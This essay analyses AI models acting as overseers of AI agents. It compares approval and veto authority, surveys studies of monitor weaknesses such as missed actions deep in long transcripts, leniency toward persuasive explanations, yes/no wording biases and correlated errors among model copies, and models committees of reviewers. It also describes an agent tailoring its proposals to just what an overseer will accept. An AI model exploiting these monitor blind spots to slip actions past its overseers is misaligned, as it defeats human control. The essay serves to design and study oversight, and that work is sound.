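2. They do so because of fatigue, limited attention, deference to a machine that is usually right, social pressure, fear of blame or loss of skill.
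3. A language model in the same position is subject to the same causes.
4. A model will therefore let harmful actions through for the same reasons.

Premise 3, that AI overseers share the failings of human ones, is the weak one. It is false for fatigue and largely true for limited attention. For deference, social pressure and fear of blame, models often behave much as people do, even though they lack the human causes. Models can also fail for reasons that don't apply to people, so showing that AI overseers lack human failings would not show that they are reliable.

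### Fatigue, habit and lost skill

A model can't tire during a shift or get out of practice, because using it doesn't change its weights, the numbers set during training. This fits the model's flat detection rate in Anthropic's planted-command study. People can also become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents approved 27.9% of it in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest.

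A model might still pick up something like a habit from the text it is given. If that text includes its own past verdicts, a long run of approvals could make another approval more likely. *AMEL* (2026) tested this by having models judge the same items after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts, 90% of which pointed the same way. The influence of the earlier verdicts didn't grow with their number, so it doesn't work like fatigue. But in *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), where models repeatedly decided how much stock to order, the first rounds continued to affect their orders after the profit margin had changed.

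A designer can prevent such habits by resetting the reviewer before each request. The reviewer will then have no record of earlier refunds, so ordinary software has to keep the running total.

### Attention in long sessions

AI models miss more as the amount of text grows, much as Mackworth's volunteers missed more signals the longer they watched. *Classifier context rot* tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 on transcripts of coding agents at work. The models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. They did worst on actions in the middle of a transcript. With 500,000 tokens before the action and 100,000 after it, detection fell to 5% for a model that answered without reasoning first. Opus 4.6's detection declined much less when it reasoned first. Inserting a reminder after every tool call helped the models catch obvious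 dangers but not subtle ones.

Models also have trouble finding the step at which an agent went wrong. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), their accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of runs. The best method in *DeFA* (2026) found the faulty step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. However, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no steady decline with length on runs from automatically generated agent systems. It did find very long runs from hand-built systems difficult, which it attributes to the irrelevant material in them.

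These results favour judging each action as it comes up, because the action is then at the end of the transcript. The models in *Classifier context rot* could identify obvious dangers when the transcript stopped right after them. An overseer that checks only occasionally may have to find the same action in the middle of hours of work. Veto holders are more likely to check only occasionally, but one that examined every action in turn would have the same advantage as an approver.

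What an overseer is told to look for also matters. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into the work of a simulated customer support agent. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged, so a small model that received only the customer's request and the reply had the same input for these runs as for clean ones and couldn't tell them apart. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults. When Mohammadi told it to check each step, it flagged all of those faults and none of 100 clean runs.

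### Judges that accept too much

People defer to automation partly because they have learned that it is usually right. Models can be just as lenient without that experience. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the good feedback but rejected less than 25% of the bad.

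Only about 7.5% of the feedback was bad, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right 92.5% of the time. A second judge that accepted 96% of the good feedback and rejected 25% of the bad would have been right only about 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most bad feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the good. Its d′ of about 1.1 is almost the same as the second judge's, so it was stricter but no better at telling good feedback from bad.

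Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias, a name that describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. The models they used as judges are now old, and it is harder to judge whether feedback on a student's program is right than to judge many commands. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reviewers catch far more than 25% of harmful actions, so models don't have to be this lenient.

An explanation from the supervised agent can make a judge more lenient. Cai, Wang and colleagues (*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, 2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without an accompanying explanation.

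| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| **Ordinary explanation** | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| **Deliberately persuasive explanation** | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Cai and colleagues found that explanations made AI judges more likely to accept an answer, without clearly changing their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Explanations with nothing specific to the answer didn't have this effect, and adding persuasive techniques to an ordinary explanation didn't increase it. Two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, although Luna was misled on a separate set of images.

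Weaker AI judges are easier to mislead. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that some of them accepted nearly every answer to a set of maths problems when they could read the reasoning behind it. Reasoning can be coherent even if it starts from a mistake.

More information doesn't always have this effect. The volunteers who judged an agent's requests to send files were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when they also saw a log of the agent's actions. The log gave them facts to check, while the explanations in Cai and colleagues' experiment were arguments for an answer. This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from its classifier while ordinary software supplies some of the missing facts.

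### Pressure and blame

A person may approve a request because a colleague is waiting, or hesitate to block one for fear of being blamed for the delay. A model has no career to protect, but its training rewards answers that people like. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested language models acting as judges for 12 biases, including deference to authority, following the majority and flattery. Even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several.

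Anthropic's AI shop manager may share a failing of human overseers. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made the shop's agents decide like "a friend who just wants to be nice." In auto mode, the classifier sometimes treats approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence" and hasn't found a change to the prompt that fixes it without making the classifier worse overall.

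Someone who fears blame may also prefer to do nothing, since people often judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful failures to act. Many models also favor inaction, even though they have no reason to fear blame.

### "Should this be approved?" and "Should this be blocked?"

A consistent reviewer that answers yes to "Should this action be approved?" should answer no to "Should this action be vetoed?", because both questions call for the same decision. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* that models often fail this kind of test. They gave GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 a series of moral dilemmas and compared the answers with those of people. The models had a stronger omission bias than people, or preference for leaving things as they are. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however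 the question was worded, which people did not.

The biases probably come from training models to be chatbots. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the version without that training had neither.

For an overseer, the effect of each bias depends on its authority and on the question it has to answer:

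| | Tendency to answer "no" | Tendency to leave things as they are |
|---|---|---|
| **Approver asked "Should this be approved?"** | Blocks more | Blocks more |
| **Approver asked "Should this be blocked?"** | Allows more | Blocks more |
| **Veto holder asked "Should this be approved?"** | Blocks more | Allows more |
| **Veto holder asked "Should this be blocked?"** | Allows more | Allows more |

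With the most natural wording of the question, a bias toward answering "no" and a preference for inaction both make an approver too strict and a veto holder too lenient. But designers can ask either kind of overseer whether to allow an action or whether to block it. Auto mode's classifier has approval authority, yet its fast filter answers "yes" to block and "no" to allow, so a bias toward "no" would make it more lenient while a preference for inaction would make it stricter. A preference for inaction can affect a reviewer only if the reviewer has some idea of what will happen if it doesn't intervene, and its prompt may not include that information.

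#### A friend, a deer and two defaults

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two powers directly. It presents 218 moral dilemmas in two versions each. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend could end its suffering. In the first version, the friend "will wait for your say-so", which gives the driver approval authority. In the second, the friend is about to do it and "will proceed unless you stop them", which gives the driver a veto.

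A model that answers "no" in both versions spares the deer under approval and lets the friend kill it under veto. Answering "yes" in both does the reverse. The proposed act therefore goes ahead more often under veto by the share of double "no" answers minus the share of double "yes" answers:

| | "No" in both versions | "Yes" in both versions | Change in acts that go ahead under veto |
|---|---|---|---|
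| **Gemma 3 12B** | 55.0% | 0.9% | +54.1 points |
| **GLM-4.6** | 25.2% | 2.3% | +22.9 points |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 17.9% | 0.5% | +17.4 points |
| **Grok 4.3** | 11.9% | 14.7% | −2.8 points |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 6.3% | 22.7% | −16.4 points |

These models didn't apply the same standard under both powers, as they would have to for approval and veto to give the same result. The direction of the effect also varied across models. In all three families where Lee and colleagues compared a smaller model with a larger one, the larger had less omission bias.

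The dilemmas exaggerate the problem, because Lee and colleagues kept only those on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. On a random sample of their original dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" in both versions 8.3% of the time. Also, none of the dilemmas involved a reviewing model with real control over an agent.

#### The word, its position and the verdict

In both versions of the deer story, answering "no" leaves things as they are, so the results can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, did more to separate such effects by running 1.35 million trials on ten recent models, varying the question, the order of the options and the labels for the answers. Huang measured each bias on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no bias.

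When answering without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong bias towards the word "no" (−0.70) and a weaker one towards whichever option came last (−0.21). It had almost no bias towards agreeing or disagreeing as such (+0.04). Part of its apparent preference for inaction in the deer test may therefore have been a bias towards the word "no".

GPT-5.6 Luna looked nearly unbiased when Huang reversed the question, but with neutral labels such as A and B, it tended to agree with whatever the question proposed (+0.42). As a reviewer, it might approve too much when asked whether to approve and block too much when asked whether to block. A tendency to answer "no" would have the opposite effect. More reasoning reduced the bias toward agreement to +0.22.

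Claude Sonnet 5, now the default classifier in auto mode, had a similar but smaller bias towards agreeing. Nobody has established that this bias carries over from moral dilemmas to shell commands, but if it does, it would make a filter that blocks commands by answering "yes" somewhat stricter. A developer who replaces the model but keeps the question may therefore change the direction of the bias.

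Other research also suggests that models do not all lean towards the same answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a tendency to answer "no" in an earlier generation of models, while *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, changed models' answers just by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", so a result from one wording deserves little trust.

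#### When the reviewer doesn't know

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) found that models tended to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions when they lacked the knowledge to answer. Reviewers often lack facts, such as whether an agent looked up a job number or invented it. If they behave the same way, an approver asked "Should this be approved?" will refuse a request it doesn't understand, while a veto holder asked "Should this be blocked?" will let the same request run. Giving models the option to answer "I don't know" generally reduced the bias, and a designer could send requests that get that answer to a person.

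Some obvious remedies make the problem worse. Lee and colleagues tried four prompts on eight models, which answered "no" in both versions an average of 30.0% of the time.

| | "No" in both | "Yes" in both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer directly** | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| **Reason step by step** | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| **State a moral principle first** | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| **Answer, argue the opposite, answer again** | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
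| **Imagine the default reversed** | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

The two prompts that performed worst had the model commit to a tentative answer first, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its later reasoning served to justify that answer. Telling a reviewer to imagine that it held the other kind of authority could therefore backfire.

Huang had more success by removing the yes-or-no answer. The models described their decisions in their own words, and a separate model recorded each decision. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions. A reviewer could similarly state in its own words whether a command should run, and another program could convert this into a permission.

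### One error, many copies

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human reviewers make different ones. Suppose 1,000 companies each receive the same harmful command, and their reviewers miss 10% of harmful commands on average. If each company has a human reviewer whose errors are independent, about 100 of the commands will run. If all the companies use the same model with the same prompt and information, the commands may nearly all run or nearly all be blocked.

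*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how closely errors matched when several copies of one model judged the same cases. For the small Qwen3 models, the correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972, where 1 would mean identical errors. Different models share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, and a higher correlation among the most accurate judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made errors in the same places.

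Shared failings matter even with a single reviewer, because it often comes from the same developer as the agent it supervises. If the agent takes "old branches" to include the shared ones, a closely related reviewer may read the words the same way and see nothing wrong with deleting them.

Models may also favour their own work. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites evidence that models better at recognising their own writing favour it more. The effect isn't universal. On one benchmark in *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges' ratings. These studies compared written answers, and a bare command to delete a branch has much less style to recognise, so the bias is more likely to affect a reviewer that also reads the agent's messages.

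Small changes to a prompt can alter decisions as well. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a DeepSeek model reviewed an agent that had republished public health information in a blog post. It called the work safe in all three runs, then unsafe when synonyms replaced some words in the safety policy. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem, and the share choosing one option rose from 4.3% in one version to 68.8% in the other.

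Like people, models are sensitive to wording, though better information seems to reduce the effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) described the same risky choices as gains or as losses. The models' share of safe choices differed by 27 to 79 percentage points between the two descriptions. The gap narrowed in all six models when they could first read two cards of information about the options.

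### The case for machines

The best reply to these findings is that developers can measure a model's failings far more easily than a person's. They can test a reviewer on 10,000 harmful commands overnight, repeat the test with different wording, and apply a correction to every copy at once. By contrast, Anthropic's test of 1,053 people produced only one planted-command result per person.

Known error rates are useful in themselves. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses cases that people have labelled to estimate how often a judge errs in each direction, then corrects its scores. The same method can estimate p, the share of an agent's actions that are harmful. If a reviewer examines every action, catches a share H of the harmful ones, wrongly stops a share F of the harmless ones, and blocks a share b overall, then

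p = (b − F) / (H − F)

With H at 90%, F at 1% and b at 1.445%, p is 0.5%, as in the earlier example. But if F is actually 0.5%, p is about 1.1%, more than twice as high. When harmful actions are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can make the estimate of p badly wrong.

Retraining is less dependable than measurement. *Classifier context rot* reports that GPT-4.1, after training to find dangerous actions in long transcripts, improved greatly on a test that closely resembled the training examples but showed no statistically significant improvement on a more realistic one. Measurements can also go out of date. The supplement to Huang's paper describes a hosted model whose behaviour changed while its name stayed the same, so an operator may need to repeat the tests even without installing anything new.

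These advantages are real, but they can be assumed only for an overseer that has been tested with the same prompt, information and session length as in use. A model whose detection rate stays constant in short sessions may still do badly after 800,000 tokens.

### The missing experiment

No controlled experiment appears to have varied only the authority given to an AI overseer. Lee and colleagues varied the default in a story, but the models had no agent to supervise, and the study didn't test what happens when an overseer gives no answer. Yan randomly assigned different permission systems, but people decided whenever an agent had to ask.

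Yan's results also show why such an experiment must control which requests the overseer receives. People who had set rules in advance approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for people who reviewed every action. But the rules had already settled some cases, so the two groups weren't judging the same requests.

A better experiment could start with matched pairs of recorded agent sessions, like Mohammadi's, that are identical except that one contains a harmful action. The same reviewing model would judge every session under both approval and veto authority, with the same policy, information and time limit. The prompt would state either that the action won't run unless the model approves it or that it will run unless the model vetoes it, and the software would enforce the stated rule.

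To separate the effect of authority from the effect of wording, the experimenters would ask half the questions in each group as "Should this run?" and half as "Should this be stopped?" They would also vary the order of the answers and use neutral labels in some trials. They would need to test several models because the direction of wording biases differs between models.

Experimenters would then make the reviewer unavailable for a known share of requests, say 5%. If the type of authority matters only when the reviewer is silent, its verdicts on the other 95% will be the same under approval and veto authority. If the verdicts differ, the type of authority changes the reviewer's judgement, and comparing d′ and the threshold would show whether the reviewer became worse at telling requests it should allow from those it should block, or only became stricter or more lenient.

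If each kind of authority were tested on a separate set of harmful actions, the experiment would need about 680 actions per set to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 85%. Testing both kinds of authority on the same actions would probably require fewer, but Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions would still be far too few. Recorded sessions also can't show whether an agent would change its behaviour in response to the reviewer's decisions, so a second stage would need live agents.

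## Several overseers at once

An operator who doubts a single reviewer can add another, but then needs a rule for combining their answers. One rule is that every overseer must approve an action, and another is that any overseer may veto it. The two rules give the same result when every overseer answers yes or no, but they differ when someone doesn't answer. Suppose an agent asks to delete old branches, and one engineer agrees while a second is on holiday. The agent may delete the branches under the veto rule but not under the approval rule.

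Two overseers can share power in four ways:

| | One yes, one no | One yes, one silent | One no, one silent | Both silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both must approve** | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |
| **Either can veto** | Doesn't run | Runs | Doesn't run | Runs |
| **Either can approve** | Runs | Runs | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |
| **Only two vetoes block** | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

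Jain and colleagues used 14 AI judges to assess programming feedback, and the judges gave no usable verdict 9.7% of the time. They compared a veto, under which four rejections made a piece of feedback invalid, with a supermajority rule that required, for example, ten acceptances. They call the two approaches conceptually equivalent, but a missing verdict counted against the feedback only under the supermajority rule, which did slightly worse. If missing verdicts were independent, all 14 judges would have given a usable verdict on only about 24% of the feedback. A rule requiring 14 acceptances would then have rejected at least 76% of it, however good it was. The veto had an advantage because most of the feedback was good, so accepting by default was usually right.

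Adding overseers causes more delays if all of them must approve an action, but makes an action less likely to go unchecked if any of them can veto it. If five overseers are each independently unavailable 2% of the time, at least one is missing for 9.6% of requests. Those requests wait if all five must approve. If any of the five can veto, the remaining overseers still check them, and an action goes unchecked only when all five are missing. However, overseers that run on the same company's servers may well fail together.

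### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways for fallible people to choose projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator accepts it. In a polyarchy, one acceptance is enough, because a project that one evaluator rejects can go to another. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

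Suppose two independent reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions and stop 1% of harmless ones. If both must approve, a harmful action runs only when both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. A harmless action runs only if both approve it, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. If one approval is enough, a harmful action runs unless both catch it, so the miss rate is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A harmless action is stopped only when both stop it, so the false-alarm rate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%. The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 50 of them harmful, with every action examined.

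| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful actions that run | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One reviewer** | 10% | 1% | 5 | about 100 |
| **Both must approve** | 1% | 1.99% | 0.5 | about 198 |
| **Either may approve** | 19% | 0.01% | 9.5 | about 1 |

Requiring approval from both reviewers prevents 4.5 more harmful actions than using one reviewer, but causes about 98 more false alarms. Accepting approval from either one allows 4.5 more harmful actions and avoids about 98 false alarms. A designer should therefore require both approvals if a harmful action is more than about 22 times as bad as a false alarm, and accept either if it is less. If the second reviewer cost nothing to run, there would be no reason to use only one.

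A second reviewer adds work, but much less in a polyarchy than in a hierarchy. In a polyarchy it examines only the actions the first reviewer refused, about 145 of the 10,000, while in a hierarchy it examines the other 9,855. Claude Code's auto mode is a polyarchy in this sense, because an action runs if either the fast filter or the slower reasoning stage passes it.

### Requiring k approvals out of n

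Between these extremes, a committee of n reviewers can let an action run if at least k of them approve. If each reviewer independently approves a certain kind of action with probability p, the chance that it runs is

Σ (n choose j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

For harmful actions in the example, p is 10%, and for harmless ones it is 99%. Three reviewers then give these results:

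| Approvals needed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| **1 of 3** | 27.1% | 0.0001% |
| **2 of 3** | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| **3 of 3** | 0.1% | 2.97% |

Requiring approval from two of three reviewers lets through fewer harmful actions and causes fewer false alarms than relying on a single reviewer. It also does better than requiring all three to approve, unless letting a harmful action through is more than about 217 times as bad as a false alarm. In a long task with 100 harmless actions, the chance of avoiding a wrongful stop is 97% if two of three must approve each action, but only about 5% if all three must.

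When all n reviewers answer, requiring k approvals is the same as letting n − k + 1 vetoes block. With three reviewers, requiring two approvals is therefore the same as letting two vetoes block, but the rules differ if one reviewer crashes. Under the two-approval rule, both remaining reviewers must approve, which makes the committee a hierarchy with a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 1.99%. Under the two-veto rule, either remaining reviewer's approval is enough, which makes it a polyarchy with a miss rate of 19% and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

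*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analysed the best committee size and level of consensus, weighing wrong approvals and wrong rejections against the cost of more evaluations. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) applied the idea to 28 language models that approved or rejected factual claims, maths solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. Li and Hai chose k, the number of approvals required, for each committee using half of the items and tested it on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing k to suit the costs of the two errors, assuming that the models erred independently, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for shared errors reduced it only a little further, to 50.77, so most of the gain came from not using majority voting by default.

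### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

If two reviewers each miss a share m of harmful actions and their misses have correlation r, the chance that both miss the same action is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

The first term is the chance if their errors are independent, and the second is the covariance of their errors. With m at 10% and r at 0.5, the result is 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%. If false alarms are equally correlated, both rules become more like a single reviewer as r rises:

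| Correlation | Both must approve: misses | Both must approve: false alarms | Either may approve: misses | Either may approve: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1% | 1.99% | 19% | 0.01% |
| **0.5** | 5.5% | 1.5% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| **1** | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |

Copies of one model may therefore add little. Researchers measured a correlation close to 0.95 for copies of small Qwen3 models. At 0.95, two copies would both miss about 9.6% of harmful actions. When Li and Hai sampled the same model three times and took the majority answer, the average loss fell by only 0.001.

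Using different models as reviewers helps more. Li and Hai found an average correlation of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. This latent correlation describes the models' underlying leanings, not their yes-or-no votes, so it can't be put directly into the formula above. If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions, a latent correlation of 0.6 implies that about 3.9% of harmful actions get past both.

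Shared errors also limit how accurate a large committee can be. In Li and Hai's simplest model, the error rate of a majority vote approaches Φ(−z/√ρ) as the committee grows, where ρ is the latent correlation between reviewers, Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and Φ(z) equals one reviewer's accuracy. With 90% accuracy and ρ at 0.6, the limit is 4.9%, about half the error rate of a single reviewer.

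A committee can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Besides these shared errors, the committee may have done worse because a simple majority vote gives weak models the same weight as strong ones.

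*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested committees that accepted a database query only if every member approved it. Every possible committee of six models that were good at writing such queries judged 492 queries written by the same six. On their own, some models accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Committees of four or five accepted far fewer wrong queries, but also fewer correct ones. Results also depended on which models were on the committee, and the best committee for one model's queries wasn't always the best for another's. An operator who uses one coding agent should therefore test a committee on that agent's work.

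Using different models as overseers doesn't help much if they all rely on the same misleading evidence, as both checks did before the Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18.

### Overseers who know different things

Overseers with different information can each catch problems that the others can't see. Control engineers study this as decentralised supervisory control, in which several supervisors each observe part of a system and a fixed rule combines their decisions. The permissive architecture allows an event unless some supervisor disables it, while the antipermissive architecture blocks an event unless some supervisor enables it. Tae-Sic Yoo and Stéphane Lafortune showed in 2002 that each architecture can solve control problems that the other can't. *A Uniform Approach to Compare Architectures in Decentralized Discrete-Event Systems* (Ritsuka and Rudie, 2022) gives a shorter proof.

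Two versions of the branch deletion illustrate the result. In both, the two reviewers can't communicate.

**Either reviewer may know of a problem.** The first reviewer can see whether a branch contains unfinished work, and the second can see whether an upcoming release needs it. The deletion is acceptable only if neither problem exists. The permissive architecture works because whoever sees a problem vetoes the deletion. The antipermissive architecture fails because each reviewer sees only half of the evidence, so neither can be sure that a safe deletion is safe. If the first reviewer enabled every deletion that destroyed no unfinished work, it would also enable the deletion of branches needed for the release.

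**Either reviewer may know of a permission.** The first reviewer reads the user's messages and the second reads the team leader's. The deletion is acceptable if either person asked for it. The antipermissive architecture works in this case because whichever reviewer sees a request enables the deletion. The permissive architecture fails when nobody has asked, because neither reviewer can rule out a request that only the other can see, so neither vetoes the deletion. If the first reviewer vetoed every deletion the user hadn't requested, it would also block deletions the team leader had requested.

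In general, the permissive architecture requires that whenever an action should be stopped, at least one overseer with power over it can tell that it should be stopped. The antipermissive architecture requires that whenever an action should run, at least one such overseer can tell that it should run. *Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems for Bisimulation Equivalence* (2011) states this second condition formally. Sometimes neither condition holds. For example, if a branch may be deleted only when the copies on two servers match, and each reviewer can see only one server, the reviewers have to compare what they see.

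A designer can use a different rule for each event, as Ritsuka and Rudie (2021) note in *Do What You Know*. For example, a system might let any single reviewer veto a deletion and any single reviewer approve a refund.

Ritsuka and Rudie also point out that "enable" has two meanings in the original permissive theory. A supervisor that enables an event may know that the event is acceptable, or may just not know of any reason to stop it. Five AI reviewers could therefore all let a deletion through even though none of them had established that it was safe. Recording "yes" and "don't know" separately would reveal this.

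### Gridlock

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Such a player has approval authority, because nothing changes if it stays silent. In his theory, adding veto players can never make change easier, and the effect depends on how far apart their preferences are.

Suppose an agent deletes branches after 60 days without use, and any change to this limit needs every overseer's agreement. Each overseer accepts a new limit only if it is closer to its own ideal than the current one. An overseer with an ideal of 30 days would accept any limit below 60. One with an ideal of 40 would accept only limits between 20 and 60, so those are the limits the two can agree on. Adding a third overseer with an ideal of 35 would not narrow this range, because it would accept all of those limits. But a third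 overseer with an ideal of 90 would accept only limits above 60, so the three could not agree on any change.

An overseer can add protection or gridlock only if it sometimes disagrees with the others. Whether gridlock is safe depends on the status quo. Gridlock protects the branches from a hasty deletion, but it can also keep an agent from closing a security hole.

Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, gave 12 copies of a language model the roles of the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men* and required a unanimous verdict. Of 18 juries, 17 failed to reach one. GPT-4o's jurors changed about one vote per trial, even when Ersoz told them to keep an open mind. The same instruction raised the average for Llama 4 Scout from two changes to six, but its juries still reached no verdict. The roles probably explain much of this, since they gave the jurors biases and, in most trials, a starting vote. The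 models are also old, and each set-up had only three trials. Still, a deadlock in a committee of overseers has the same effect as silence, so the designer has to decide whether the action runs when that happens.

In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), several parties voted on changes to a model they shared. Requiring unanimity let a mistaken party block a correct change, but requiring only two votes out of three let two parties pass a change that harmed the third, because the change didn't affect the other two. An overseer responsible for something the others don't care about, such as customers' privacy, may therefore need its own veto.

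### Counting on the next overseer

Reviewers may also check less carefully because they expect someone else to catch any problems. Suppose two reviewers can each veto an action, and each would catch 90% of harmful actions if it examined everything. If each examines only a random half, each misses 55% of harmful actions, and about 30% get past both. A single reviewer that examined everything would miss only 10%. The two reviewers do better than one careful reviewer only if each examines more than about 76% of the actions.

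*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this diffusion of responsibility in teams of Claude agents. In one task, a manager and eight programmers built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose between lives and money. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by a single agent, but with Sonnet 4.6 the gap was only about one point.

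Srinivasan and colleagues tried requiring each programmer to get approval for their part from a separate reviewer, another programmer or the manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system worked better, though not with every model. Adding a written safety specification made the improvement more reliable.

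The programmer in charge of safety could also change anyone's code, which a reviewer with only approval authority can't do. But that power doesn't fully explain the result. In another version, Srinivasan and colleagues made every programmer responsible for safety and told them to fix any problem they found, but this didn't close the gap. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was about 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. The difference fell to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the whole system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. In a second task, building a news recommender, these behaviours explained less of the gap.

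Overseers can also influence one another if they see each other's answers. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told models that simulated peer reviewers supported a wrong answer. With two such reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer. Supposed reviewers from the model's own family had more influence than a mixed group, and swapping the order of two reviewers changed accuracy by up to 24 points. This is conformity more than diffusion of responsibility. A simple remedy is to collect each overseer's vote before showing it anyone else's.

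## How the supervised agent responds to each kind of authority

A single overseer or a committee can judge only what the supervised agent proposes. The agent may ask for more or less, ask again after a refusal, or avoid asking at all, depending on how it expects the overseer to respond. Its proposals may therefore differ under approval and veto authority. The argument that the two can give the same result relied on the proposals being the same.

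### The power to propose

In Oregon in the 1970s, school officials had to put large budgets to a local vote, and voters could only accept or reject them. If they rejected a budget, spending fell back to an amount fixed by law. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, pointed out that officials who want to spend as much as possible will propose the largest budget that most voters prefer to the fallback.

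The same reasoning applies to a single overseer. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a company's files, and the possible degrees of reorganisation are points on a line. The files are now at −4, the overseer prefers 0, and the agent prefers 10. The overseer will accept any point from −4 to 4, since these are at least as close to 0 as the files are now. The agent therefore proposes 4. The overseer gains nothing, because 4 is as far from 0 as −4 was, while the agent's distance from its ideal falls from 14 to 6.

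| Status quo | Agent proposes | Overseer's distance from its ideal | Agent's distance from its ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−12** | 10 | Falls from 12 to 10 | Falls from 22 to 0 |
| **−8** | 8 | Stays at 8 | Falls from 18 to 2 |
| **−4** | 4 | Stays at 4 | Falls from 14 to 6 |
| **−1** | 1 | Stays at 1 | Falls from 11 to 9 |
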